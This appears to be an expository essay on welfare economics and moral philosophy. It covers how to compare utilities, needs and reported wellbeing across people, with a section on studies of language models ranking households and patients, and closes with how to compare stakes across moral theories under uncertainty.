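If we multiply Ben's numbers by ten, they still share a unit with Ana's. The unit is now a shift of 10 percentage points from A to B and 30 from C to B, which again raises both utilities by 1. The sum favours A on the original numbers and C on the new ones, even though both sets of numbers have a common unit. Caradonna and Raines show that every way of assigning utilities has a common unit whenever no person's gradient is a combination of the others'. The theory therefore hardly restricts k for two people who want different things.

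A larger group imposes more restrictions. Suppose Mia joins them, with utilities of 0.85, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. Ana's and Ben's original numbers determine a unit, which raises Mia's utility by 0.66, so we have to multiply her numbers by about 1.5 to make all three people's utilities comparable. If we had multiplied Ben's numbers by ten, we would have to multiply hers by about 3.2. Her scale depends on theirs, but k is still undetermined.

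Sometimes there is no common unit. Suppose B were worth only 2.5 to Ben, halfway between A and C. His gradient would be (−2.5, 2.5), and the weighted sum of their gradients would be zero with weights of 1/3 for Ana and 2/3 for Ben. Every change that helps one of them would then hurt the other, so nothing could serve as a common unit, since more of it has to be better for both. Numbering their preferences differently would not change this. The theory therefore provides no unit in cases of pure conflict, where a designer may need one most.

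### One sum, several units

Caradonna and Raines consider a planner who has comparable utilities and uses them only to compare gains and losses, not levels. They prove that if the planner also satisfies Arrow's independence condition, respects unanimity and treats everyone anonymously, the planner must rank states by the sum of the utilities. They justify the comparability of gains, which d'Aspremont and Gevers had assumed, and show that the result still holds when they exclude utilities with no common unit.

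The sum of people's utilities depends on which common unit the planner uses. Caradonna and Raines illustrate this with lotteries over money prizes, where everyone agrees on the best and worst prize. They show that Harsanyi's weighted sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash product all add up comparable utilities, but in different units.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben will both receive the same prize of 0, 50 or 100 dollars. Ana's utilities for the prizes are 0, 0.5 and 1, and Ben's are 0, 0.8 and 1. The planner can give them 50 dollars each for certain or choose a gamble that pays them either 100 dollars each or nothing. Ana prefers the gamble if the chance of winning is above 50%, and Ben prefers it if the chance is above 80%.

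| What adding the commodity does | Resulting rule | Chance of winning above which the planner gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Moves probability from 0 to 50 dollars | A weighted sum, with 1.6 times as much weight on Ana's numbers | 61.5% |
| Moves probability from 0 to 100 dollars | Relative utilitarianism | 65% |
| Multiplies the chance of every prize above 0 by the same factor | The Nash product | 63.2% |

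The first commodity raises Ana's utility by 0.5 and Ben's by 0.8 for the same shift in probability, so dividing their utilities by 0.5 and 0.8 makes the gains equal. The second gives both people's utilities the same range. The third multiplies both expected utilities by the same factor, which adds the same amount to their logarithms. Adding the logarithms ranks options in the same order as multiplying the utilities. With a 64% chance of winning, relative utilitarianism favours the certain 50 dollars, while the other two rules favour the gamble.

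Only these kinds of unit and their combinations are possible in a sufficiently diverse group. This bears on Weymark's objection that the cube of expected utility represents a person's preferences just as well as expected utility does. Suitably scaled expected utilities share a unit in such a group, and so do their logarithms, but the cubes generally would not. This gives Caradonna and Raines a reason to single out expected utility that Harsanyi lacked. Sen's part of the objection still applies, because utilities with a common unit may not measure wellbeing.

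### Two tax reforms

Money metrics can fail the gradient test even when everyone faces the same reference prices. Caradonna and Raines give an example with two goods and three households, which spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their incomes on the first good. The third household has twice the income of each of the others. A planner can raise the price of either good with a small tax, and both taxes raise the same revenue.

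The money metrics have no common unit when the reference prices make the first good twice as expensive as the second. At a bundle with one unit of each good, their gradients are (2/3, 4/3), (4/3, 4/3) and (2, 1), which sum to zero when weighted by 6, −9 and 4. The logarithms of the money metrics do have a common unit, which is scaling up a household's whole bundle.

| | Total loss from taxing the first good | Total loss from taxing the second good | Better reform |
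|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithms, which share a unit | 0.65 | 0.88 | Tax the first good |
| Money metrics | 1.55 | 1.31 | Tax the second good |

Caradonna and Raines call the money-metric sum incoherent because no common unit could justify adding those numbers. Paul Samuelson, who helped develop money metrics, had already called adding them up a "perversion".

The example doesn't show that the missing unit alone causes the reversal. If the reference prices equal the current prices, which are the same for both goods, the two taxes tie on the money-metric sum. If the second good's reference price is twice the first's, taxing the first good comes out better, as it does with logarithms. Logarithms also count equal percentage losses equally, so the richest household's loss counts for less than it would in dollars. This household spends most of its income on the first good, which helps explain why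 taxing that good comes out better with logarithms. Someone who thinks a dollar should count the same for every household would reject that result, and having a common unit doesn't prove them wrong.

### Choosing among units

Caradonna and Raines's theory shows when a planner can consistently treat several people's utilities as amounts of one thing. They don't claim that comparable utilities measure how people feel. Where several units are available, they say that choosing among them takes further economic or moral considerations. Their results on which units exist for a given set of preferences are mostly local, meaning they apply to small changes from the status quo.

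The choice of unit determines which of the two patients counts as valuing the appointment more. If a unit is the value to each patient of an extra dollar of income, the appointment is worth 300 units to the rich patient and 30 to the poor one. If a unit is instead the value of the same percentage increase in income, the appointment is worth about twice as much to the poor patient. Both units are consistent with the patients' offers, so the designer of the booking system has to decide on other grounds whether equal dollars or equal percentages should count equally.

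## Comparing needs and reported wellbeing

The designer of the booking system could ignore both offers and give the appointment to whichever patient needs it more. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) argued that people already seem to compare claims in this way. He imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man's willingness to go hungry is good evidence that he wants the monument more than food. Yet few people think his claim to help with the monument is as strong as a claim to help with getting enough to eat would be.

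Scanlon calls a standard for comparing people subjective if it depends only on their preferences, and objective otherwise. Suppose a man would rather have stone for a monument than food. On a subjective standard, the monument is more urgent. On an objective standard, food can be more urgent, and the man may still sell his food to buy stone. The standard concerns what other people owe him, and they can owe him food without owing him whatever he would trade it for.

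The example is good evidence that preference strength doesn't determine how urgent a claim is, but it doesn't show what does. Scanlon himself thought the reasons for using an objective standard were inconclusive and possibly circular. If we tell the man that hunger harms him more than the lack of a monument, he can reply that our idea of harm already puts food first.

### What counts as a need

In the 1980s, the philosopher David Wiggins proposed that a person needs something if they will be harmed without it in every future that is both realistic and morally acceptable. By this test, Ben, whose heating has failed, needs the repair if nothing else would protect his lungs from the cold. Ana, the cellist, doesn't need a soundproofed room if she can practise at a nearby school, but she may need one if she has nowhere else to practise and would lose her living.

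In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough argue that people are seriously harmed when they can't take part in the life of their society. They conclude that everyone needs physical health and autonomy, which is the ability to make informed choices about what to do. They list eleven things that support these two needs in any culture, including food and water, housing, health care, physical security and education. Each counts as a need only until having more of it would no longer improve health or autonomy, so a second bathroom, for example, would not count.

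Amartya Sen instead counts capabilities, the things a person is able to do or be, such as being well nourished or getting around town. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting has the capability to be well nourished. Sen's approach also allows for differences in what people can do with the same resources. For example, a wheelchair user may need more money than a neighbour to have the same ability to get around.

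These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the man with the monument. If he could afford a decent diet but buys stone instead, he has the capability to be well nourished, but his health may still suffer. On all three accounts, Ben can count as needing heating even if he has stopped complaining about the cold.

### Weighing one need against another

Most people have several needs, so ranking people by need brings back the problem of choosing an index. As Pivato points out, a factor such as health has to be split into further factors before anyone can measure it, and those factors require weights too.

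Suppose the housing association scores three tenants from 0 to 10 on health and housing, where 10 means the need is fully met. It can afford a repair for one tenant, which would raise both of that tenant's scores by the amount in the last column.

| | Health | Housing | Index with equal weights | Index with 3/4 of the weight on health | Gain from repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
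| Ben | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Mia | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Mia is the worst off if the weights are equal, but Ben is once health has more than 5/8 of the weight. A doctor and a housing officer could therefore agree on every score in the table and still disagree about who is worst off. Sen left such weights to public discussion rather than trying to derive them from a theory.

The association could avoid the weights by setting a separate threshold for each need. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum takes this approach to capabilities and denies that plenty of one makes up for a lack of another. But if both thresholds are 5, Ben falls short on health and Mia on housing, and neither repair would end the shortfall. The association would still have to decide which shortfall matters more.

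Even if everyone accepts the same index, the choice of tenant depends on the rule that the association applies to it.

| Rule | Equal weights | 3/4 of the weight on health |
|---|---|---|
| Bring as many tenants as possible up to 5 | Ben | Ben or Mia |
| Help the worst-off tenant | Mia | Ben |
| Choose the largest gain | Ana | Ana |
| Choose the largest gain, counting points below 5 three times | Ben | Ben |

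With equal weights, the threshold rule passes over Mia because she is too badly off for one repair to bring her up to 5. If the threshold were 4, she would get the repair. Helping the worst off avoids this problem, but it would favour Mia even if the repair did almost nothing for her. Choosing the largest gain gives no priority to people in hardship. The last rule gives them priority, but somebody has to choose the multiplier. If points below 5 counted only twice, Ana and Ben would tie under equal weights.

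Public services resolve this conflict in different ways. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, note that American homelessness services put the most vulnerable households first, while medical triage often favours the patients who would improve most. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) compares the two policies in a simple model. Two households have welfare levels w₁ and w₂ and would gain I₁ and I₂ from a resource that only one can have. If household 1 is worse off, a needs-based policy yields total welfare of w₁ + w₂ + I₁, while giving the resource to whichever household gains more yields w₁ + w₂ + max(I₁, I₂). The model assumes that gains are unrelated to starting welfare, so the better-off household gains more about half the time. Where the worst off usually gain most, the two policies will conflict less often.

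Measuring needs is also difficult. *AllotNet* (2026), which proposes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, describes Novissi, a cash programme in Togo that used phone data to find the poorest 29% of households. In a rural evaluation, this method missed 53% of the households it was meant to reach, and better weights would not have helped those households.

### Asking people how their lives are going

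Researchers can ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, and let each person decide how much weight to give needs such as health. A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point on this scale for one person for one year. A programme that raises the life satisfaction of 100 people by half a point for two years produces 100 WELLBYs.

Adding WELLBYs assumes that a point means the same for everyone, and that going from 2 to 3 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8. Comparing better lives with longer ones also requires a zero point. Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* reports a pilot survey of 128 people. On average, they said they would be neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at 5.3, and indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3. An extra year of life at 6 is worth 0.7 WELLBYs if we count from 5.3,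 but 4.7 if we count from 1.3. Raising someone else's satisfaction by one point for a year is worth 1 WELLBY, which is more than the extra year of life with the first zero point and much less with the second.

Suppose Ben, after years in cold flats, rates his life satisfaction a 6. He may have become more satisfied, which is called adaptation. Or he may be as dissatisfied as ever but have lowered his standard for a 6. A correction for scale use should change his number only in the second case. If he has adapted, his 6 is accurate, and the question is whether satisfaction is the right thing to compare.

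### Correcting for differences in scale use

Researchers can detect differences in how people use a rating scale by having them rate the same short descriptions of imaginary lives, called vignettes. Suppose P rates two lives 2 and 8, and Q rates the same lives 4 and 6. The gap between the lives is six points on P's scale and two on Q's, so one of Q's points equals three of P's. A rating of q on Q's scale corresponds to 3q − 10 on P's.

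If one policy would raise P's life satisfaction from 5 to 7 and another would raise Q's from 5 to 6, P's raw gain is twice as large as Q's. After the correction to P's scale, Q's 5 stays a 5 but Q's 6 becomes an 8, so Q gains three points and P gains two.

This works only if P and Q judge the two lives the same way and the points on each person's scale are evenly spaced. A converted score can sometimes suggest that these conditions don't hold. If Q reported a 7, the formula would convert it to an 11, but P's scale stops at 10. Either Q's life is better than any life P could report, or Q's points are not evenly spaced.

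The economist Angus Deaton has questioned whether people see the lives in the same way. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports that he and others worry that respondents feel different amounts of empathy for the person in a vignette, or fill in missing details from their own circumstances. If Q has a supportive family and imagines one for the person in the worse life, Q may be giving a 4 to a better life than the one P had in mind.

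Benjamin and colleagues therefore added questions about pictures, such as how dark a circle is, which are less open to interpretation. They surveyed 3,358 online workers, a diverse but unrepresentative sample, who answered on sliders from 0 to 100. Apart from random errors, each person's answers to these calibration questions were roughly a linear function of everyone else's. So two numbers can describe how someone uses the scale: a shifter for how high their ratings tend to be, and a stretcher for how much of the scale they use.

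Stretchers and shifters both varied substantially between people. When respondents answered again about seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in stretchers and about half of the variation in shifters persisted. Correcting for scale use and random errors reduced the variance in reported wellbeing by more than half, so much of the apparent inequality in wellbeing came from how people answered. The correction also strengthened the relation between people's height in ordinary units and their rating of their own height from 0 to 100, which suggests it removed real differences in scale use.

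Other results support treating reports as roughly comparable, at least for averages. The correction barely changed the estimated relations between life satisfaction and demographic characteristics, although it changed several of the relations for anxiety. Scale use also varied much more within demographic groups than between them, which means many individual differences should cancel out when researchers compare large groups.

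An assistant choosing between Ana and Ben can't rely on differences in scale use cancelling out. Benjamin and colleagues warn that with a realistic number of calibration questions, corrected scores for individuals are biased and noisy. About two fifths of the variation in scale use was specific to particular kinds of question, and having people judge circles can't correct for the part specific to life satisfaction. In comments on the paper, Kaiser (2026) notes that one of its assumptions is that people perceive the calibration items in the same way. He had called the method a "major methodological innovation" in an earlier evaluation for The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025).

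Even when everyone uses the same scale, the steps between its points may also represent unequal differences in wellbeing. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) re-examines more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers, allowing for the mildly uneven spacing found in its experiments. The direction of effects on wellbeing was very robust, but their relative sizes were not. A designer needs those relative sizes when two people want different things.

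Statistical methods that use only the order of the answers don't necessarily avoid the problem. One of them, ordered probit, assumes that the satisfaction behind the answers follows a bell curve. Fabian et al. (2024) show that if the answers also follow a bell curve, this assumption amounts to assuming that the points on the scale are evenly spaced.

*Does life-satisfaction inequality measure societal inequality?* (Barrington-Leigh, 2026) describes a substantial share of respondents who use only a few favourite numbers on the scale. Someone who rounds to 0, 5 or 10 would report an improvement from 7 to 8 as a gain of five points and an improvement from 3 to 4 as no change.

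### Language models as judges of need

An AI system could predict people's life satisfaction instead of asking them. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries, using four models that are now well behind the best available. On a ten-point scale, the models' average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression, which had the advantage of being fitted to the same survey. The errors were largest for people who rated their lives 4 or lower.

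The models also understated differences between countries. In the survey, satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries, but the models predicted nearly the same slope everywhere. A system that used these predictions to decide where extra income would help most would underestimate how much it would help people in poorer countries. Even accurate predictions would reproduce differences in how people use the survey's response scale, because the models predict people's answers.

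In other experiments, models decide who should get help. Pokharel and colleagues had two small models compare households from homelessness records in St. Louis. The records covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The models judged about 40% of the possible pairs in each group, and an algorithm turned their choices into a ranking. When the same model ranked the same households twice, the correlation between its two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between the models' rankings and the vulnerability score that the city's services used ranged from −0.20 to 0.22.

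Low agreement with an official score doesn't prove the models are wrong, since critics have accused the score of bias and of oversimplifying needs. The score also predicted caseworkers' decisions poorly. Among single adults, it had a 69% chance of ranking a household that received intensive help above one that didn't, while guessing would give 50%. The figure was 53% for families and 51% for young people. The instability of the models' rankings is harder to excuse, because a household's place in the queue could depend on which run the service used. Privacy rules limited this test to models that could run locally, so stronger systems may do better.

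In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tested consistency by repeating the rankings and by counting how often a model's choices between pairs formed cycles like Condorcet's. They compared three small models on the homelessness records and on emergency patients. Qwen gave the most stable rankings across runs but did worst on the test for cycles on three of the four datasets. Neither test can detect a bias that a model applies consistently.

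A model's priorities can also depend on how many cases it compares at once. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026), a Qwen model ranked a hand injury above ringing in the ear when it ranked ten complaints together. When it had to choose between only these two, it picked the ear complaint in 199 of 200 runs. If this happened in a clinic, the number of people waiting could change which of two patients was treated first.

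Models also differ over whether to help the worst off or the person who would do best. Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models ten pairs of households that 458 online workers had judged in an earlier study. One household in each pair would get long-term housing and the other an emergency shelter. When the models had only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, each was highly consistent. Seven favoured the household with the lower risk, while GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always favoured the one with the higher risk. The online workers had also split into these two groups.

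Some standards of fairness avoid comparing people. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own, which each person can judge by their own values. It is equitable if everyone is equally satisfied with their share, which requires comparing satisfaction across people. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people often care more about equitability, while four leading models of the time more often chose envy-free divisions and tolerated large inequalities. The models may therefore use a different standard from people, even when both choose the same division.

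Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, measured agreement between models and people more directly by giving models the same questions about dividing treasure that 150 people had answered, such as whether a given share was acceptable. The models' answers matched those of the corresponding person 55% to 67% of the time, depending on the model, and newer or larger models did not reliably do better. People disagree with each other, so no model could have matched everyone. Agreement was highest for very small and very large shares, where people also agreed most among themselves. Agreement on these extreme shares is weak evidence about close cases, and the study left out fairness based on need.

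Han and colleagues also trained two models on the human answers. The models mostly learned to give the majority's answer rather than reproduce the range of human judgements. A designer who measured success only by agreement with the most common answer would count this as progress, even though the minority's view had disappeared.

Models and people may agree about the facts of a case but disagree about what should follow. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 19 configurations of 12 models on a choice between two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. In a related set of cases, models and people gave almost the same average rating of such patients' responsibility for their behaviour (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5). But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without that history, while reasoning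 models did so in 9.4% of their choices and the other models in 24.7%. Most configurations preferred to choose at random, and the models rated allocation based on past behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 out of 7).

The two patients have the same need, so the disagreement is about whether responsibility should weaken a claim to have that need met. Training the models to match the human majority would remove the disagreement, but it would not show that the majority is right. The people in the original study were mostly Western and educated, and other groups might decide differently.

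## Comparing how much is at stake on different moral theories

A doctor may be unsure whether heavy drinking should count against a patient who needs a kidney, and measuring need more carefully can't settle this. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and the one who drank heavily would live one year longer with it than the other. Option A gives the kidney to the patient who drank, and option B gives it to the other patient. The doctor has a credence of 0.6 in a benefit theory, on which only years of life matter, and 0.4 in a responsibility theory, on which it also matters how the patients became ill.

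MacAskill and colleagues treat such doubts much like doubts about facts. Their default rule is to maximise expected choice-worthiness, which for an option A is

EC(A) = Σⱼ P(Tⱼ) × CWⱼ(A)

Here P(Tⱼ) is the decision-maker's credence in theory Tⱼ, and CWⱼ(A) is the choice-worthiness of A on that theory. If A is better by one unit on the benefit theory, and B is better by k of the same units on the responsibility theory, A's expected choice-worthiness minus B's is 0.6 − 0.4k. So B has the higher expected choice-worthiness if k is greater than 1.5, even though the doctor thinks the benefit theory is more likely.

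This sensitivity to stakes is the main attraction of the rule. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) compares it to wearing a seatbelt, which makes sense even though a crash is unlikely, because a crash would be so much worse than the inconvenience. But the doctor can't apply the rule without some idea of k.

### The sceptics

Gracely and Hudson denied that choice-worthiness can ever be compared across theories, and Broome thinks that it almost never can. Brian Hedden argues for a similar conclusion using total utilitarianism, on which we should maximize the sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism, on which we should maximize the average. Suppose we could raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. Total happiness would double, rising by 6 billion times the original average, while the average would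 fall by half. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the gain is 12 billion times the loss. Hedden thinks it is crazy that only someone at least 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism could then reject the change.

We could instead count a unit of average happiness as 12 billion units of total happiness, so that the two theories balance at equal credences. But if the population rose only to 13 billion, with the same fall in the average, the loss on the average theory would be 12 times the gain on the total theory. If it rose to 2.4 trillion, the gain would be 199 times the loss. Hedden concludes that whatever exchange rate we choose, one theory will swamp the other in some cases.

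This may not count against the comparison. On total utilitarianism, the stakes grow without limit as the population grows, so a fair exchange rate should reflect that. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, who studied these cases in depth, are inclined to accept the result. MacAskill and colleagues point out that nobody would use a similar argument against a hypothesis about facts. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the blast might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists ruled this out, the possibility would have dominated any calculation about whether to go ahead, but that was no reason to think that destroying the planet would be less bad.

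A more general argument is that each theory's unit is arbitrary, just as Ben's was. Makins calls this the scale problem and distinguishes it from the reference problem, which is that some theories conceive of choice-worthiness so differently that it is unclear what comparing them would mean. The scale problem arises even for someone who is certain that healthcare should favour the worse off and unsure only how much extra weight to give them.

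MacAskill and colleagues reply that the argument would rule out comparisons that seem obvious. If animals have the same rights as humans, killing them is a much graver wrong than if they don't. It also makes sense to say that Laura used to consider stealing from big corporations mildly wrong and now considers it outrageous. A sceptic can answer that such remarks only describe how an act ranks against other acts, so Laura now ranks stealing lower than she used to. MacAskill and colleagues object that this wouldn't explain why a small chance that eating chicken is gravely wrong seems to be a reason to order something else. Many people find this kind of caution reasonable, but the reply won't convince those who don't.

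### Why equal say doesn't measure stakes

The scaling rules discussed earlier give a value of k for any two theories that measure choice-worthiness on an interval scale, but they are poor accounts of how much is really at stake. Suppose one version of utilitarianism counts only humans, while another also counts animals, each at half the value of a human.

| | Humans only | Humans and animals | Humans and animals, scaled to the same range |
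|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody exists | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

The natural comparison gives humans the same value on both theories. But if we equalise the ranges, anyone who comes to believe that animals matter must also conclude that humans matter only a fifth as much as before. The same rules have odd implications for someone who stops believing in the value of art, then of other people's welfare, and finally of his own happiness. Each time he loses one of these beliefs, the things he still values must become more important to fill the same range, until he values nothing.

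Methods that don't use real comparisons have another problem. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory*, argues that following the theory one finds most credible can lead to a series of choices that is worse, in expected moral value, on every theory one has any credence in. He finds the same problem with variance normalisation and some voting methods.

### Looking for common ground

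Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli both suggested basing the unit on something two theories agree on. Ross would look for two options whose difference in value is the same on both theories. The difficulty is explaining what makes the difference the same. Sepielli gave a precise answer in 2009, proposing that if two theories agree on the ratio between two gaps in choice-worthiness, then each gap is the same size on both.

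MacAskill and colleagues test this with a utilitarian theory, which counts years of life equally, and a prioritarian theory, which values a life at the square root of its length in years. Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live to 25 if we save her. Each rescue is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian theory. On both theories, saving the second girl adds as much value as saving the first, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units by Sepielli's rule.

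But if Annie and Betty are 64, each rescue is still worth 9 on the utilitarian theory, while on the prioritarian theory it is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54. The theories again agree that the two rescues are equally valuable, so one prioritarian unit now equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. (The book rounds 0.54 to 0.5 and gets 18.) The rule therefore gives inconsistent exchange rates, which is why Sepielli abandoned it.

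He also considered defining the unit by a standard example, much as scientists once defined the kilogram by a metal cylinder. The unit might be the difference in choice-worthiness between listening to music and killing for fun. But this difference is much larger on utilitarianism than on egoism, on which only the agent's own interests matter. Even the value of one person enjoying a cup of tea can't serve as the standard, because on average utilitarianism it shrinks as the population grows.

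Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, relies on shared values instead of shared ratios. He imagines Clara, who is certain that she should produce as much value as possible and that pleasure is valuable, but is unsure whether beauty is too. A hedon is a unit of pleasure, and an aestheton is the amount of beauty worth one hedon on the theory that values both. If Clara's credence in the pleasure-only theory is p, the expected value of an option O is

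EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O)

Clara counts pleasure in full because it has the same value on both theories, but she discounts beauty by the chance, p, that it has no value. If p is 0.7, restoring a garden that yields 2 hedons and 10 aesthetons has an expected value of 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5, so it beats a party that yields 4 hedons.

The doctor can use the same method if years of life also matter on the responsibility theory. Suppose that on this theory, the second patient's lack of responsibility for the illness counts as much as three extra years. Option B is then better than A by 3 − 1 = 2 years, so k is 2 and the second patient gets the kidney. Equalising the ranges of the two theories would have set k to 1 and favoured the patient who drank.

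This assumes that a year of life is worth the same on both theories. Tarsney acknowledges that such assumptions sometimes fail. For example, Clara might think that if moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks, pleasure is the only value, but that if they aren't, morality is only the pursuit of whatever people happen to value, including pleasure and beauty. She would then have no obvious reason to assume that a unit of pleasure matters equally in both cases.

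MacAskill and colleagues raise another difficulty. Suppose someone divides her credence among three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge. On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty, and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If every unit keeps its value across theories, a unit of pleasure would be worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney answers that a value stays constant only when other things are equal, and that someone with such credences needs an explanation of why it changes. MacAskill and colleagues think this begs the question, since sceptics deny that anyone needs to have beliefs about how values compare across theories.

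Their objection seems strong against Tarsney's method as a full account of what makes comparisons true, but his aim is more limited. He calls groups of theories with enough in common "comparability classes". He argues that if comparisons are possible within even some of these classes, the fact that other comparisons are impossible is no reason to ignore stakes everywhere. The doctor's two theories belong to such a class if the only thing in doubt is whether responsibility matters.

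### The same ranking with higher stakes

Suppose a woman believes that her relatives' welfare matters five times as much as strangers' welfare, because family relationships add value to it. She then comes to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally. This could be true in two ways.

| | Value of a relative's welfare | Value of a stranger's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Her original view | 5 | 1 |
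| Benthamite utilitarianism | 1 | 1 |
| Kinship utilitarianism | 5 | 5 |

On Benthamite utilitarianism, family relationships add no value, while on kinship utilitarianism, everyone stands in a relationship to the agent that adds as much value as family does. The two theories rank all options in the same order and agree on the ratios between the differences in value, but every difference is five times as large on kinship utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues call kinship utilitarianism an amplified version of the Benthamite theory.

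The difference matters when she is uncertain which theory is right. Suppose she has a credence of 0.8 in a theory on which breaking a promise is 1 unit worse than keeping it, and 0.2 in a utilitarian theory on which breaking it does more good. If the utilitarian theory is Benthamite and the gain is also 1 unit, she should keep the promise, because 0.2 is less than 0.8. If it is kinship utilitarianism, the gain is 5 units, and she should break the promise, because 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is more than 0.8.

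A sceptic will say that these are two descriptions of one theory. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the theories explain the wrongness of killing differently. On both, killing reduces welfare, but on kinship utilitarianism it also violates a special relationship. They think different feelings are fitting too, such as disappointment that her family matters less than she thought, or a new sense of connection with strangers. This makes it plausible that the theories are distinct, but it is less clear that a difference in explanation always brings a difference in stakes, since finding a second reason why an act is wrong doesn't automatically make the act worse.

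MacAskill and colleagues draw on a debate about physical quantities to explain what makes one theory's stakes higher than another's. Some philosophers think that mass is a property of the object itself that explains why one object is heavier than another. Others think that only relations such as "heavier than" are fundamental. Only the first group can easily make sense of a universe exactly like ours except that everything is twice as massive. MacAskill and colleagues argue that options likewise have amounts of choice-worthiness in themselves. On this view, k compares the amount by which B would be better if the responsibility theory were true with the amount by which A would be better if the benefit theory were true. Both amounts lie on a universal scale, so neither theory needs to contain the other's unit.

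The proposal requires moral quantities to exist whether or not any option has them. MacAskill and colleagues think this is a small further assumption for anyone who already believes in moral facts. They accept that the proposal makes sense only on some views about the nature of morality, so someone unsure about those views may still face theories that can't be compared.

A universal scale turns the question about k into a question about how much credence each version of a theory deserves, so it doesn't show which comparison is correct either. The doctor might give 0.3 to a version of the responsibility theory on which k is 1 and 0.1 to a version on which it is 4. Option B then gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.7, against 0.6 for A. MacAskill and colleagues suggest choosing these credences in the usual way, by considering cases and arguments. The woman should favour Benthamite utilitarianism if she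 changed her mind because it is simpler, and kinship utilitarianism if she changed it because it seemed arbitrary which people she was related to.

In principle, every positive value of k corresponds to a different version of the theory. MacAskill and colleagues observe that wildly amplified versions deserve much lower credence, but those versions may still determine the decision. A credence of one in 100,000 in a version where k is a million adds 10 units in favor of B, which settles the doctor's decision. Credence has to fall faster than the stakes rise to prevent this, and it is hard to see what evidence would show how much faster.

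### Comparisons that result from deliberation

Ross also suggested starting with the decision and working backwards. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that favours A and 0.9 in one that favours B. If it is still appropriate for her to choose A, then at least nine times as much must be at stake on the first theory as on the second.

MacAskill and colleagues object that Ross's method gets the order of explanation backwards. In their example, Kate has a credence of 0.8 in ordinary views about spending money and 0.2 in Peter Singer's view that she has strong obligations to relieve extreme poverty. It seems appropriate for her to donate because we already believe that much more is at stake on Singer's view. Tarsney adds that Ross's method doesn't explain why a particular number of units on one theory equals a given wrong on the other.

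The philosopher Stefan Riedener accepts that comparisons depend on what we ought to do under uncertainty, and gives this idea a constructivist form. On this account, no fact about k holds independently of morally uncertain people. The correct comparison is whatever someone would reach by deliberating ideally about what to do, following certain norms for forming beliefs. One candidate norm is epistemic conservatism, which is the norm of changing one's beliefs no more than necessary. A doctor who had always counted only years of life, and began to suspect that responsibility matters too, would have no reason to revise the value of a year. Keeping that value fixed makes k equal to 2 again.

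Constructivism needs no abstract moral quantities, and it offers the explanation Ross's method lacked. It also gives a person's starting point a large role. Two people might have equal credences in the promise theory and in impartial utilitarianism, though one reached utilitarianism by reducing the value of family and the other by raising the value of strangers. Conservatism seems to lead them to different values of k, and so perhaps to different decisions about the same promise. A constructivist can say that each decision is right for the person who makes it, but anyone who thinks k is a fact about morality will find this hard to accept.

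### Doing without the theories' own numbers

Jennifer Rose Carr tries to avoid comparing theories at all. As *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* explains her proposal, people divide their credence among hypotheses about how choice-worthy an option really is, whichever theory is true. If λ stands for each possible amount, the formula becomes

EC(A) = Σ λ × P(the true choice-worthiness of A is λ)

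The doctor would ask directly how likely it is that B is truly better than A, and by how much. Someone might similarly estimate a house's price without first deciding which theory of house prices is correct.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, objects that the problem doesn't come from theories. Someone may be unsure whether a fish's suffering is as bad in itself as a human's, without having any complete theory in mind. To fill in Carr's formula, she still has to justify treating a unit under one answer as equal to a unit under another. Aboodi thinks Carr's method can be put into practice, but the method doesn't supply this justification by itself. An estimate of a house's price has a unit because prices are in pounds or dollars, and the doctor needs something that plays the same role.

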